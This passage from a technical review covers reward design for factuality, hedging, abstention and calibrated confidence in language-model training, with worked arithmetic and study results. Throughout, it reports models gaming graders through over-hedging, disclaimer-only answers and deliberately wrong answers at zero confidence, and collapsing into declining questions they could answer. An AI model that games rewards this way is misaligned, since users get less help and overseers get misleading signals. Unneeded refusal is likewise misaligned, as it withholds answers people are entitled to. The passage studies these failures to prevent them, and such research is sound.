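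The reproduction is weaker evidence against FactGRPO than its headline suggests. Precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with 21.2 in the original study, but the reproduction ran for only 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, and updated only a small set of added weights.

The other methods reproduced in part when Amatya and colleagues followed each one's original set-up more closely:

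- FLAME improved factual precision, but not without the loss of helpfulness that its developers said it avoided.
- FactAlign's released model beat its starting model by 2.7 points, while a retrained version lost 2.6.
- KnowRL's released model reproduced its higher accuracy on attempted short questions, but it declined 93% of them and its correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500.
- FAITH gained 0.3 points on average, against a published 1.2 for the comparable version.

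The common benchmark covers only one training run per method, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. The choice of evidence mattered more than the choice of method. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points for every model that wrote long answers, and changed how those models ranked.

### How graders count "may" and "possibly"

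A factuality reward can also encourage hedging, depending on how the grader treats a sentence such as "She may have been born in 1950." Suppose an answer makes ten claims and the evidence supports eight. Without hedges, it scores 0.73 under S/(1+T). The table shows how hedging changes that score.

| Treatment of a hedged claim | Hedging only the two unsupported claims | Hedging all ten |
|---|---|---|
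| Skip it | 0.89 | 0 |
| Remove the hedge and check the claim | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Accept it, since it may be true | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Reject it as unsupported | 0.73 | 0 |

A grader that accepts hedged claims gives the strongest incentive to over-hedge, because hedging everything scores as well as hedging only the mistakes. A grader that skips hedged claims rewards hedging the claims most likely to be wrong, at least under S/(1+T). Under plain S/T, a policy could score 1.0 by hedging all but its two safest claims, which is the two-claim exploit in a full-length answer. If the grader removes hedges before scoring, they don't affect the factuality score, so a preference reward that penalises them will tend to determine how much the model hedges.

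VeriScore's instructions for extracting claims don't specify how to treat hedges such as "may" or "possibly". They exclude opinions, advice and hypotheticals, such as statements using "would be" or the subjunctive. Human annotators can also disagree about hedged wording. One claim was that parents *can* choose traits such as eye colour, but according to a source, they *could* in theory. Two annotators accepted the claim and one called it inconclusive.

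Evidence from a related task suggests that extractors often remove hedges. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that several language models turned hedged statements into plain facts when condensing information into an AI agent's long-term memory. Automatic similarity checks may miss the change. On a scale where identical meanings score near 1, "Alice is an admin" scored 0.91 or 0.92 against versions with "probably" or "might", and 0.90 against a confident paraphrase. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) uses similarity scores of this kind to measure whether extracted claims are faithful to the original sentence. Its other rules check for compound claims, missing names or numbers, and repetition, so a claim that lost its "may" could pass every check.

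Other graders leave more room for evasion. Wang and colleagues used one that doesn't require evidence for disclaimers and opinions. An answer containing only disclaimers would count as error-free and, if well formatted, could score at least 0.8 even after the deduction for low information. A detailed answer with twenty claims, each 95% likely to pass, would average at most 0.36.

None of these studies measured how often factuality graders skip, accept or reject claims with "may" or "possibly", so developers need to test their own graders on matched pairs of hedged and unhedged claims. If hedging a false claim makes the grader skip it or count it as supported, the reward encourages hedging. Running the same test on true claims shows whether needless hedging lowers the reward.

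A grader that fails this test needs a separate rule for hedges. The *ClaimDiff-RL* penalty applies to any hedges beyond one per 90 words, whether or not the doubt is justified. *LoGU* (2024) instead turns each hedged point into a short question for the model, and counts the hedge as correct only if the model gets the question wrong. If a model hedges six points and answers four of them correctly when asked, only two hedges were justified. This takes an extra question for every hedge, but it distinguishes real uncertainty from hedging to avoid being marked wrong.

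## Rewarding a model for saying it does not know

A model can avoid mistakes by abstaining, or declining to answer, but most training gives it no reason to. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI argued that this kind of grading, in training and in benchmarks, teaches models to guess. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), Che, Yuan and colleagues summarise the remedy Kalai and colleagues proposed, which is to take points off for wrong answers, give little or no credit for abstaining, and tell the model the stakes. A language model trained this way can end up declining questions it nearly always gets right, although the remedy is sound for a rational test-taker.

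### What a wrong answer should cost

In the usual version, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ and an abstention earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − λ × (1 − p)

which is above zero when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 0.50 at λ = 1 and 0.82 at λ = 4.5. A developer who thinks one wrong answer cancels out nine right ones would set λ to 9, and the model should then answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. C. K. Chow published the same rule in 1970 for recognition systems that could reject an input.

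Some researchers fix the penalty at 1 and vary a, the reward for abstaining. The threshold is then (1 + a)/2, so a = 0.5 gives the same threshold as λ = 3.

### TruthRL's three-valued reward

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, trained two open models with GRPO, using the three-valued reward at λ = 1. They compared it with a two-valued reward, which gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the two-valued reward scores them all the same and the model learns nothing from it. The three-valued reward gives the abstentions a positive advantage and the wrong answers a negative one.

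The table shows averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents to consult.

| Documents | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Yes | Two-valued reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes | Three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| No | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No | Two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
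| No | Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

With documents, the model trained on the three-valued reward gave right answers 7.8 points less often than the model trained on the two-valued reward, and wrong answers 28.9 points less often. If the two models did equally well on the questions they both answered, the two-valued model was right on only about 21% of the questions that the other declined. That is well below the 50% threshold, so most of the abstentions were justified.

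Wei and colleagues also varied the abstention reward on CRAG, the question set they used for training. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 moves the threshold from 0.50 to 0.75. The model declined another 9.7% of the questions, which reduced right answers by 6.1 points and wrong ones by 3.6 points. It would therefore have answered about 63% of the newly declined questions correctly, which is between the two thresholds, as the rule predicts. They recommend a reward of 0 because it gave the best balance, but they measured balance as right answers minus wrong ones, which is the λ = 1 reward itself.

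### The abstention trap

The same reward can also make training fail. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. With 64 examples per batch, the model soon abstained on every question. Every response in a group then earned 0, so all the advantages were zero and learning stopped. With larger batches, the model kept answering some questions, but its accuracy still dropped early in training.

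Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap and trace it to the groups of responses that the model learns from early on. Most of the groups that mixed abstentions with answers had only wrong answers, and GRPO favours abstaining in every such group. If two of eight responses abstain and six are wrong, each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, for any wrong-answer penalty above zero.

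KARL's reward depends on whether any answer in the sampled group is right. If at least one is, a right answer earns 1, and wrong answers and abstentions both lose 1. If none is, an abstention earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1. In the first stage of training, half the questions use a plain accuracy reward, which keeps the model answering. In the second stage, all of them use the new reward. The table shows the results on Natural Questions.

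| Training | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: declined | Qwen2.5-7B: right | Qwen2.5-7B: wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Accuracy only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

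Models trained with KARL get more questions right than those trained with the three-valued reward, but also more wrong, partly because KARL sets a lower threshold for answering. Suppose the other seven responses in a group of eight all attempt the question, and each attempt is right with probability p. Abstaining then earns 1 only if all seven are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)⁷, while answering earns 1 with probability p. Abstaining therefore has the higher expected reward only if p is below about 0.20. On right answers minus wrong ones, KARL scores higher than the three-valued reward with Llama (26.0 to 23.4) but lower with Qwen (2.1 to 6.8). If each wrong answer subtracts 4.5 points, KARL scores lower with both.

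Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, object that the three-valued reward fixes the threshold at 0.50 however hard the question is. Their method leaves the reward alone and adjusts the advantage of each abstention by adding

1 − 2 × (share of the group's attempted answers that are right)

Suppose four of eight answers abstain, one is right and three are wrong. TIAR raises the abstentions' advantage from 0.38 to 0.88. If three are right and one is wrong, TIAR lowers it from −0.38 to −0.88. The adjustment is zero when half the non-abstaining answers are right, which is also where the original advantage changes sign. TIAR therefore encourages abstention more strongly when the accuracy of those answers is below 0.50 and discourages it more strongly when accuracy is above 0.50, but it doesn't move the threshold.

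Averaged over a benchmark of 31 datasets, TIAR slightly improved the quality of abstentions and left accuracy about the same. It beat the plain three-valued reward on 17 of the 31 datasets, which is close to what chance would give. Each result comes from a single training run.

### Why the reward and the KL penalty fade together

Che and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail to prevent a collapse into abstention, even when the starting model answers most questions, because the penalty's effect weakens at the same rate as the reward's.

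Suppose λ is 4.5 and half the training questions are easy and half are hard. When the model answers, it is right on 90% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones. Answering an easy question therefore earns an average reward of 0.45, while answering a hard one loses 3.4. The best policy would answer only the easy questions and average 0.225 per question overall. At the start of training, the model answers 88% of each kind.

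Che and colleagues describe the choice by P, the probability of answering, and its log-odds v = ln(P/(1 − P)), which training moves up or down. The collapse then has four steps:

1. The same weights set v for every question, so an update on a hard question also lowers v for the easy ones. The loss of 3.4 outweighs the gain of 0.45, and the model answers less of everything.
2. The reward's pull on v is P(1 − P) × the average payoff of answering. As P approaches zero, so does this pull, because the model hardly ever samples an answer to learn from.
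3. The KL penalty's pull back towards the starting value v₀ is β × P(1 − P) × (v₀ − v). It contains the same factor, P(1 − P).
4. Once the model mostly abstains, both pulls are close to zero, and it stays there for a long time.

The table shows both pulls on an easy question with β = 0.01.

| Probability of answering | P(1 − P) | Reward's pull towards answering | KL penalty's pull towards answering |
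|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.0050 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0045 | 0.00065 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.000045 | 0.000011 |

If P falls equally for both kinds of question, the average reward is −1.475 × P. It starts at −1.30 and rises to −0.15 when the model answers 10% of questions and −0.015 when it answers 1%. Under the conditions of the proof, its distance from zero shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. A developer watching only the reward curve would see steady improvement, although the model never gets near the available 0.225.

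The collapsed policy is not the best one under the training objective. The exact formula for the KL-penalised optimum gives an increase by a factor of e⁴⁵ in the odds of answering an easy question. Che and colleagues prove that a policy with a separate setting for each question would reach the right decisions without collapsing. Collapse happens because gradient steps move shared weights and the signal that separates easy questions from hard ones can shift v by only a limited amount.

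Some familiar safeguards fail for related reasons. Abstaining on everything adds only β × ln(1/0.12), or about 0.02, to the KL penalty in the example, while it raises the reward by 1.30. An entropy bonus, which rewards varied behaviour, shrinks by the same factor. Discarding groups in which every answer abstained and sampling new ones, as DAPO does, uses more samples per step but still pushes the policy in the same direction. A reversed KL penalty, averaged over the starting model's answers, would keep the policy answering some questions because the penalty grows without limit as the probability of answering approaches zero, but RLHF does not normally use that version.

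### Silent on questions it can answer

Che and colleagues then looked for the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using short factual questions. They restricted the model's first token to two options, one that began an answer and one that refused, so they could read the exact probability of answering. They mixed questions the model usually got right with others it usually got wrong, so that answering every question lost points.

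The researchers tracked 500 held-out questions that the model could answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The model had stopped answering questions it could still get right, which is an extreme case of uncertainty inflation.

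A control removed the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions but kept their KL penalty and the same random choices. The median then stayed at 1.000 throughout, again in all three runs. This is strong evidence that losses on the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed run, the reward gradient was zero and the gradient of the KL penalty on the choice to answer was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control, the reward gradient at the same step was 108.

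A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version collapsed just as fast but later recovered. This model was more cautious from the start. When it had the option to refuse, it answered only about half of the questions it could answer. During training, its probability of answering dropped to about 0.0001 and stayed there for roughly 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900, the median climbed back to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65 because the model was still declining many questions. The theory allows for this recovery because the pulls shrink without reaching zero. However, few developers would keep training a model for thousands of steps while it refuses to answer.

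### How GRPO changes the penalty

Unlike GRPO, those runs did not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. Once the model mostly abstains, this division cancels the chosen penalty on wrong answers, just as it can cancel a penalty on needless refusals.

Suppose one answer in a group of eight attempts the question and the other seven abstain. If the attempt earns a reward of r, the group mean is r/8 and the standard deviation is |r| × √7/8. The attempt's advantage is therefore

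(r − r/8) / (|r| × √7/8) = ±√7, or about ±2.65

A right answer gets +2.65, and a wrong one gets −2.65 whether λ is 1, 4.5 or 9. On average, the update therefore favours answering whenever the model is right more than half the time, so the threshold for answering falls to 0.50.

At λ = 4.5, the model should decline a question that it gets right 70% of the time, because answering earns an average reward of −0.65. But when only one answer in a group attempts the question, that attempt's average advantage is 2.65 × (0.7 − 0.3), or +1.06, so GRPO trains the model to go back to answering. The penalty becomes effective again when several answers in a group attempt the question. In a group with one right answer, one wrong answer and six abstentions, the two attempts' advantages sum to −1.67. The two effects balance when the model attempts such questions on the order of once per group. Group size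 then has more effect than λ on how often the model abstains on these questions.

At λ = 1 the error makes no difference, because the intended threshold is already 0.50. For a stricter threshold, dropping the division restores the intended penalty, but the runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B show that this does not prevent the collapse.

### When a model collapses and when it does not

Che and colleagues' proof needs three conditions. Answering every question must lose points on average, the questions must share a limited signal for deciding whether to answer, and the model must be able to abstain during training. Their fix removes the third condition by having the model always answer and state its confidence during training. A confidence threshold for abstaining is applied only afterward.

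The first condition is the easiest to check, and it explains some of the disagreement between studies. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams and varied the reward for abstaining. Without the option to abstain, Granite-3.3-2B got 46.8% right and Qwen-3-4B got 67.5%.

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite declined | Qwen declined |
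|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

Granite went from declining 7% of the questions to declining 78% as the threshold passed its accuracy. Qwen's accuracy was above all four thresholds, and it never stopped answering altogether. The test set had only about 100 questions, but Granite's jump is far too large to be due to chance.

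The same comparison fits some of the other results. On Natural Questions, the Llama model in KARL began with more wrong answers than right ones. On CRAG with retrieved documents, both models in TruthRL began with more right answers than wrong ones. TruthRL's results on CRAG without documents do not fit. Both models began with more wrong answers than right ones, so answering everything would have lost points. Yet after training, Llama-3.1-8B still answered over half the questions (38.7% right, 16.3% wrong), and Qwen2.5-7B answered about a third (24.9% right, 8.7% wrong). These scores are too high for policies collapsing towards silence. The first condition is therefore a warning sign, but it does not make collapse certain. The TruthRL models may have had a clear enough signal of which questions they could answer.

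AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from 2025, also scores a right answer 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. Che and colleagues counted at least 33 of the more than 36 frontier models it covered as scoring below zero, which means those models gave more wrong answers than right ones. The count doesn't include the much stronger models released since, but it shows that λ = 1 could already be too harsh for training a capable model on questions this difficult.

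### Accuracy can catch up with the penalty

Training can also raise a model's accuracy, so a penalty for wrong answers that is slightly too high at the start may not remain too high. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school maths problems for 100 steps, without dividing by the standard deviation. The model began with 70.1% of its answers right, so answering and abstaining would earn the same average reward at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They tested penalties above and below this critical value.

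| Penalty λ | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Runs | Problems declined after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 2 | 99% or more |

At the highest penalty, the model declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At a penalty of 2.93, which is also above the critical value, it kept answering because its accuracy passed 75% within 40 steps. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between the model's improving answers and the abstentions that replace them. At 9.38, accuracy reached only 77% to 80%, short of the 90% it needed, and the model stopped answering within 80 steps.

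Below the critical penalty, the model kept answering most of the problems on which its chance of success was below the threshold. At a penalty of 2.93, it declined 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, but only 1% of the rest. Even so, most of these runs ended with a model that answered nearly everything or nearly nothing, so the penalty gave little control over how often it declined.

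### Starting with a mild penalty

If a penalty is safe once the model is accurate enough, it makes sense to start with a low penalty and raise it later. Bottman and Oblomkov tested such a schedule on a logic task in which one verdict earned a sure reward and the other earned a larger reward only with a valid proof. Taking the sure reward corresponds to abstaining. A model trained on the harsh version from the start attempted the provable verdict on only 4% to 15% of the relevant problems by step 40 and on 20% to 47% by step 160. A model trained first on a reward for valid proofs alone, then on the harsh version, ended up attempting it on 78% to 82%.

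Bottman and Oblomkov's criterion also applies to abstention, although they did not test their schedule on it. A developer would raise the penalty λ only once the model's accuracy on the questions it answers is above λ/(1 + λ) for the new value. If the model gets 80% of those questions right, the penalty could be up to 4. KARL's first stage follows a similar idea, but KARL switches to its second stage at a fixed point in training.

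The mild stage must leave some abstentions for later training to reinforce. When Gao and colleagues used only the accuracy reward in KARL's first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again in the second. Jha and colleagues found the same problem with open-ended maths problems, where Granite said "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time before training and never afterwards. They got it to abstain by first fine-tuning it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". It then declined 39% of the problems, but its share of right answers fell from 46% to 35%, probably in part because the random examples taught it to abstain regardless of what it knew.

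## Rewarding calibrated confidence

Training can also require a model to answer every question and state how likely its answer is to be right, a number that researchers call verbalised confidence. The reward depends on how well this number matches the outcome, so a model loses points for stating high confidence in a guess or low confidence on a question it nearly always gets right. The aim is calibration, where answers given at 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The reward must be chosen carefully, because some plausible versions teach a model to answer wrongly on purpose.

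### Why the true probability is the best report

Glenn Brier proposed the most common score in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. It is the squared gap between the stated confidence c and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the average penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's report does not affect the last term, and the squared term is zero only when c = p. The model therefore scores best by reporting the true probability. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

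Many reasonable-looking penalties are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the unsquared gap between stated confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). An answer with a 70% chance of being right then loses 0.42 on average at a stated 70% but only 0.30 at a stated 100%, so the penalty trains the model to exaggerate its confidence.

The Brier score penalizes underconfidence as well as overconfidence. A model that is right 95% of the time but reports 60% confidence loses an extra 0.35², or about 0.12, per question on average.

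Researchers usually report three measures of the result: expected calibration error (ECE), AUROC and the average Brier score. ECE sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that ECE can mislead when used alone. A model that is right 60% of the time and says 60% every time has an ECE of zero, but its stated confidence can't be used to tell which answers to trust.

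### Correctness minus squared error

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the Brier score with an ordinary reward for right answers. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

A right answer at 80% confidence earns 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64. If the model states confidence c and is right with probability p, its average reward is p² − (c − p)². This is highest when the model reports its confidence honestly (c = p), which earns p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

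They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining two passages. They removed one of the needed passages from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone. The classifier in the third row is a second language model trained to predict whether the first one's answers are right.

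| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The model trained on correctness alone must have reported nearly 100% confidence almost every time, because a model that is wrong 37% of the time and always reports 100% confidence has an ECE and a Brier score of exactly 0.37.

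Most of RLCR's improvement in Brier score, from 0.37 to 0.21, came from matching average confidence to accuracy. A model with the same accuracy that gave 62.1% confidence on every question would score 0.235, so only about 0.025 of the improvement came from telling easy questions from hard ones. The match between average confidence and accuracy transferred imperfectly to new kinds of question, where the ECE was still 0.21.

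A separate test found a larger drop in accuracy. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on maths with both rewards. RLCR lowered average accuracy on maths benchmarks from 56.9% to 54.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 66.6% to 66.0% for Qwen3-8B, and from 59.5% to 52.1% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The proof that calibration does not reduce accuracy applies to the best possible policy, and a training run may stop well short of it.

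### When a wrong answer pays better

A developer who cares a lot about calibration might double the weight on the Brier term. An honest answer then earns p(2p − 1) on average. At p = 0.3 that is −0.12, compared with 0.09 under RLCR. The model can do better by writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which earns a reward of 0 because the grader marks the answer wrong and the stated confidence is accurate.

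Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. The next table gives the average reward for an honest answer under four schemes. The log score, another proper scoring rule, is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

| Reward | 30% chance of being right | 60% chance | 90% chance |
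|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Correctness plus log score | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 |
| Minus the Brier score, with no correctness reward | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 |

Where the entry is negative, a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns a higher reward. This happens below a 50% chance of being right with the doubled Brier term, and below about 65% with the log score. If calibration is the only reward, it happens on every question the model is not certain to get right.

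Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with Dr. GRPO on a similar version of HotpotQA with passages removed. Accuracy by difficulty was as follows:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
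| Minus the Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled term, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as expected from the arithmetic. Some of its final answers were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

The exploit appeared on only some datasets. On DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, both the doubled Brier term and the log score drove accuracy to almost zero. On BigMath, an easier set, the doubled term lowered accuracy by less than half a point at every difficulty level, even though the model got only about a third of the hardest problems right. It also did little harm on the original HotpotQA. Tan and colleagues leave the reason open. The shared-weights mechanism behind the abstention collapse may explain the difference, since writing "Unknown" at zero confidence amounts to abstaining. After training on correctness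 alone, the model was right on about 42% of the altered HotpotQA questions and on 39% to 53% of DeepMath problems, depending on difficulty. On the original HotpotQA it was right 66% of the time, so honest answers probably earned more reward on average than the exploit did.

### Conditions for a scheme that cannot be exploited

Tan and colleagues describe any such reward by two functions, f(c) for a right answer at confidence c and g(c) for a wrong one. A scheme resists the exploit if it meets three conditions:

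1. Higher confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
2. The true probability is the best report.
3. The average reward for an honest report rises with the chance of being right.

An honest report of confidence p earns p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p) on average. Honesty maximizes the average reward, so a small change in the report has no first-order effect on it, and the average grows with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). The third condition therefore requires a right answer to earn at least as much as a wrong one at the same confidence. Since f rises and g falls, f(p) − g(p) is smallest at the lowest confidence the model can state, so it is enough to check there.

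If the Brier term has weight k, a right answer at zero confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so k must not exceed 1 if a right answer is never to earn less than a wrong one. The log score fails this condition at any weight if confidence can reach zero, because a right answer can then lose an unlimited amount. A developer can fix this by limiting the range of confidence and using a small weight, for example a range of 1/203 to 202/203 and a weight of about 0.19. Models trained with that weight were about as accurate as those trained on correctness alone.

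### Answer always, abstain later

RLCR gives calibration a weight of 1 relative to correctness, the largest that passes. If the model states its confidence honestly, its average reward is p², where p is its chance of being correct. This reward barely rises with p when p is small. If the model improves its chance on a hard question from 2% to 3%, its average reward rises by only 0.0005, compared with 0.01 under a plain correctness reward. Che and colleagues therefore recommend weighting correctness above calibration. With twice the weight on correctness, the same improvement raises the average reward by 0.0105.

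The extra weight completes their fix for the abstention collapse. With this fix, the model always answers during training, and a confidence threshold applies only when the model is in use. An operator who wants a different penalty for wrong answers can change the threshold without retraining the model.

In theory, the repair works because the model reports a confidence every time. In the average update, the Brier score pulls the reported confidence c towards the true probability p with a force of 2(p − c). Unlike the pull on a choice between answering and abstaining, this force does not shrink as the model becomes more cautious. Che and colleagues also found that making the confidence reward constant below the threshold can bring the problem back, because the reward then exerts no pull on low reports.

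They tried this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with the same mixture of questions that had made the model stop answering. Over three runs, coverage rose from 47% to 78–81%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version reached 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

However, Che and colleagues read these confidences with a linear probe, a small trained layer that computes a number from the model's internal representation of the prompt. They did not test confidence that the model states in words, and the argument about the steady pull does not directly apply to it.

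### Why stated numbers bunch together

When a model writes its confidence as text, it samples from a limited set of numbers. Wang and colleagues show that the average training update for a number is its current probability multiplied by how much better it scores than the average choice. Training therefore rarely reinforces a number the model rarely writes. If "30%" has a probability of one in a thousand, it appears in about one of every 125 groups of eight answers.

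Models usually start out overconfident. In three open models, fewer than 5% of responses to a set of maths problems had a stated confidence below 50%, and the wrong answers also clustered at high values. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the calibration error fell during training but the AUROC did not rise, because the model had mostly switched between a few confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one benchmark than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. RLCR still helped on the wider set of maths benchmarks, where the AUROC was 0.82 for the trained model and 0.72 for the original.

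Their remedy is a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. For each question they sample 50 answers and give each a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and that answer's correctness (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, its right answers get a target of 65% and its wrong ones 15%, so the average across all its answers is 30%. They then draw the same number of examples for each target, so the model trains on the whole range of confidence levels. The model learns the target confidence for every answer but learns to imitate the reasoning in only the right ones.

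| RLCR on Qwen3-8B | Maths accuracy | Maths AUROC | Maths ECE | AUROC on other subjects | ECE on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra stage | 65.3% | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| With the extra stage | 67.2% | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

The extra stage improved AUROC and ECE for all five reinforcement learning methods tested. Without reinforcement learning, it lowered AUROC on other subjects from 0.66 to 0.61, so it works best as preparation for reinforcement learning.

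### Grading at every threshold at once

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, literally applied the remedy for guessing that Kalai and colleagues proposed. They put a random threshold t in each training prompt, told the model to answer only if its confidence exceeded t, and penalised wrong answers by t/(1 − t). The threshold had little effect on how often the model declined to answer, and the model declined too often even when told that mistakes carried no penalty.

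They then had the model state a confidence instead, and calculated the reward it would have earned at each threshold if it had abstained whenever its confidence fell short. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and an abstention earns 2t − 1, which makes t the break-even point. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward is

2 × confidence × correctness − confidence²

This is RLCR's reward in another form. Training on it is equivalent to training for every level of risk at once, so one model can serve users with different tolerances for mistakes.

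Wu and colleagues also tried an average that gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which produces a clipped log score. A third version used the final estimate of PPO's value model, which already learns to predict the reward, instead of a stated confidence. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, with a smoothed version of ECE.

| Source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Smoothed ECE |
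|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, after training on correctness only | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Stated, all thresholds weighted equally | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Stated, extreme thresholds emphasised | 36.4% | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Value model | 38.7% | 0.88 | 0.06 |

With only 100 problems, the differences in accuracy are too small to rank the three methods. All three produced much better-calibrated confidence than training on correctness alone.

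Wu and colleagues also tested the maths-trained models on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The error was 0.82 for the untrained model, 0.67 for the value model and 0.46 with equal weighting. They describe 0.46 as comparable to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45, but this makes the small model look better than it is. Gemini was right 54.5% of the time, so it could get an error of about 0.45 by claiming certainty on every answer. The small model was right 5.8% of the time, so for its error to be 0.46, it must still have claimed a confidence of roughly 50% on average.

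The same approach can attach a confidence to each step of a long solution, even though only the final answer is checked. One option is to multiply the steps' confidences and score the product. Ten steps at 80% each give a product of 11%, which may be appropriate for a wrong solution, but each step still looks reliable. Wu and colleagues got better results by scoring the lowest confidence among the steps, which encourages the model to find the weakest step. The error on individual steps was 0.46 before training, 0.31 after training with the product, and 0.26 after training with the minimum.

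### Leaning towards caution or confidence

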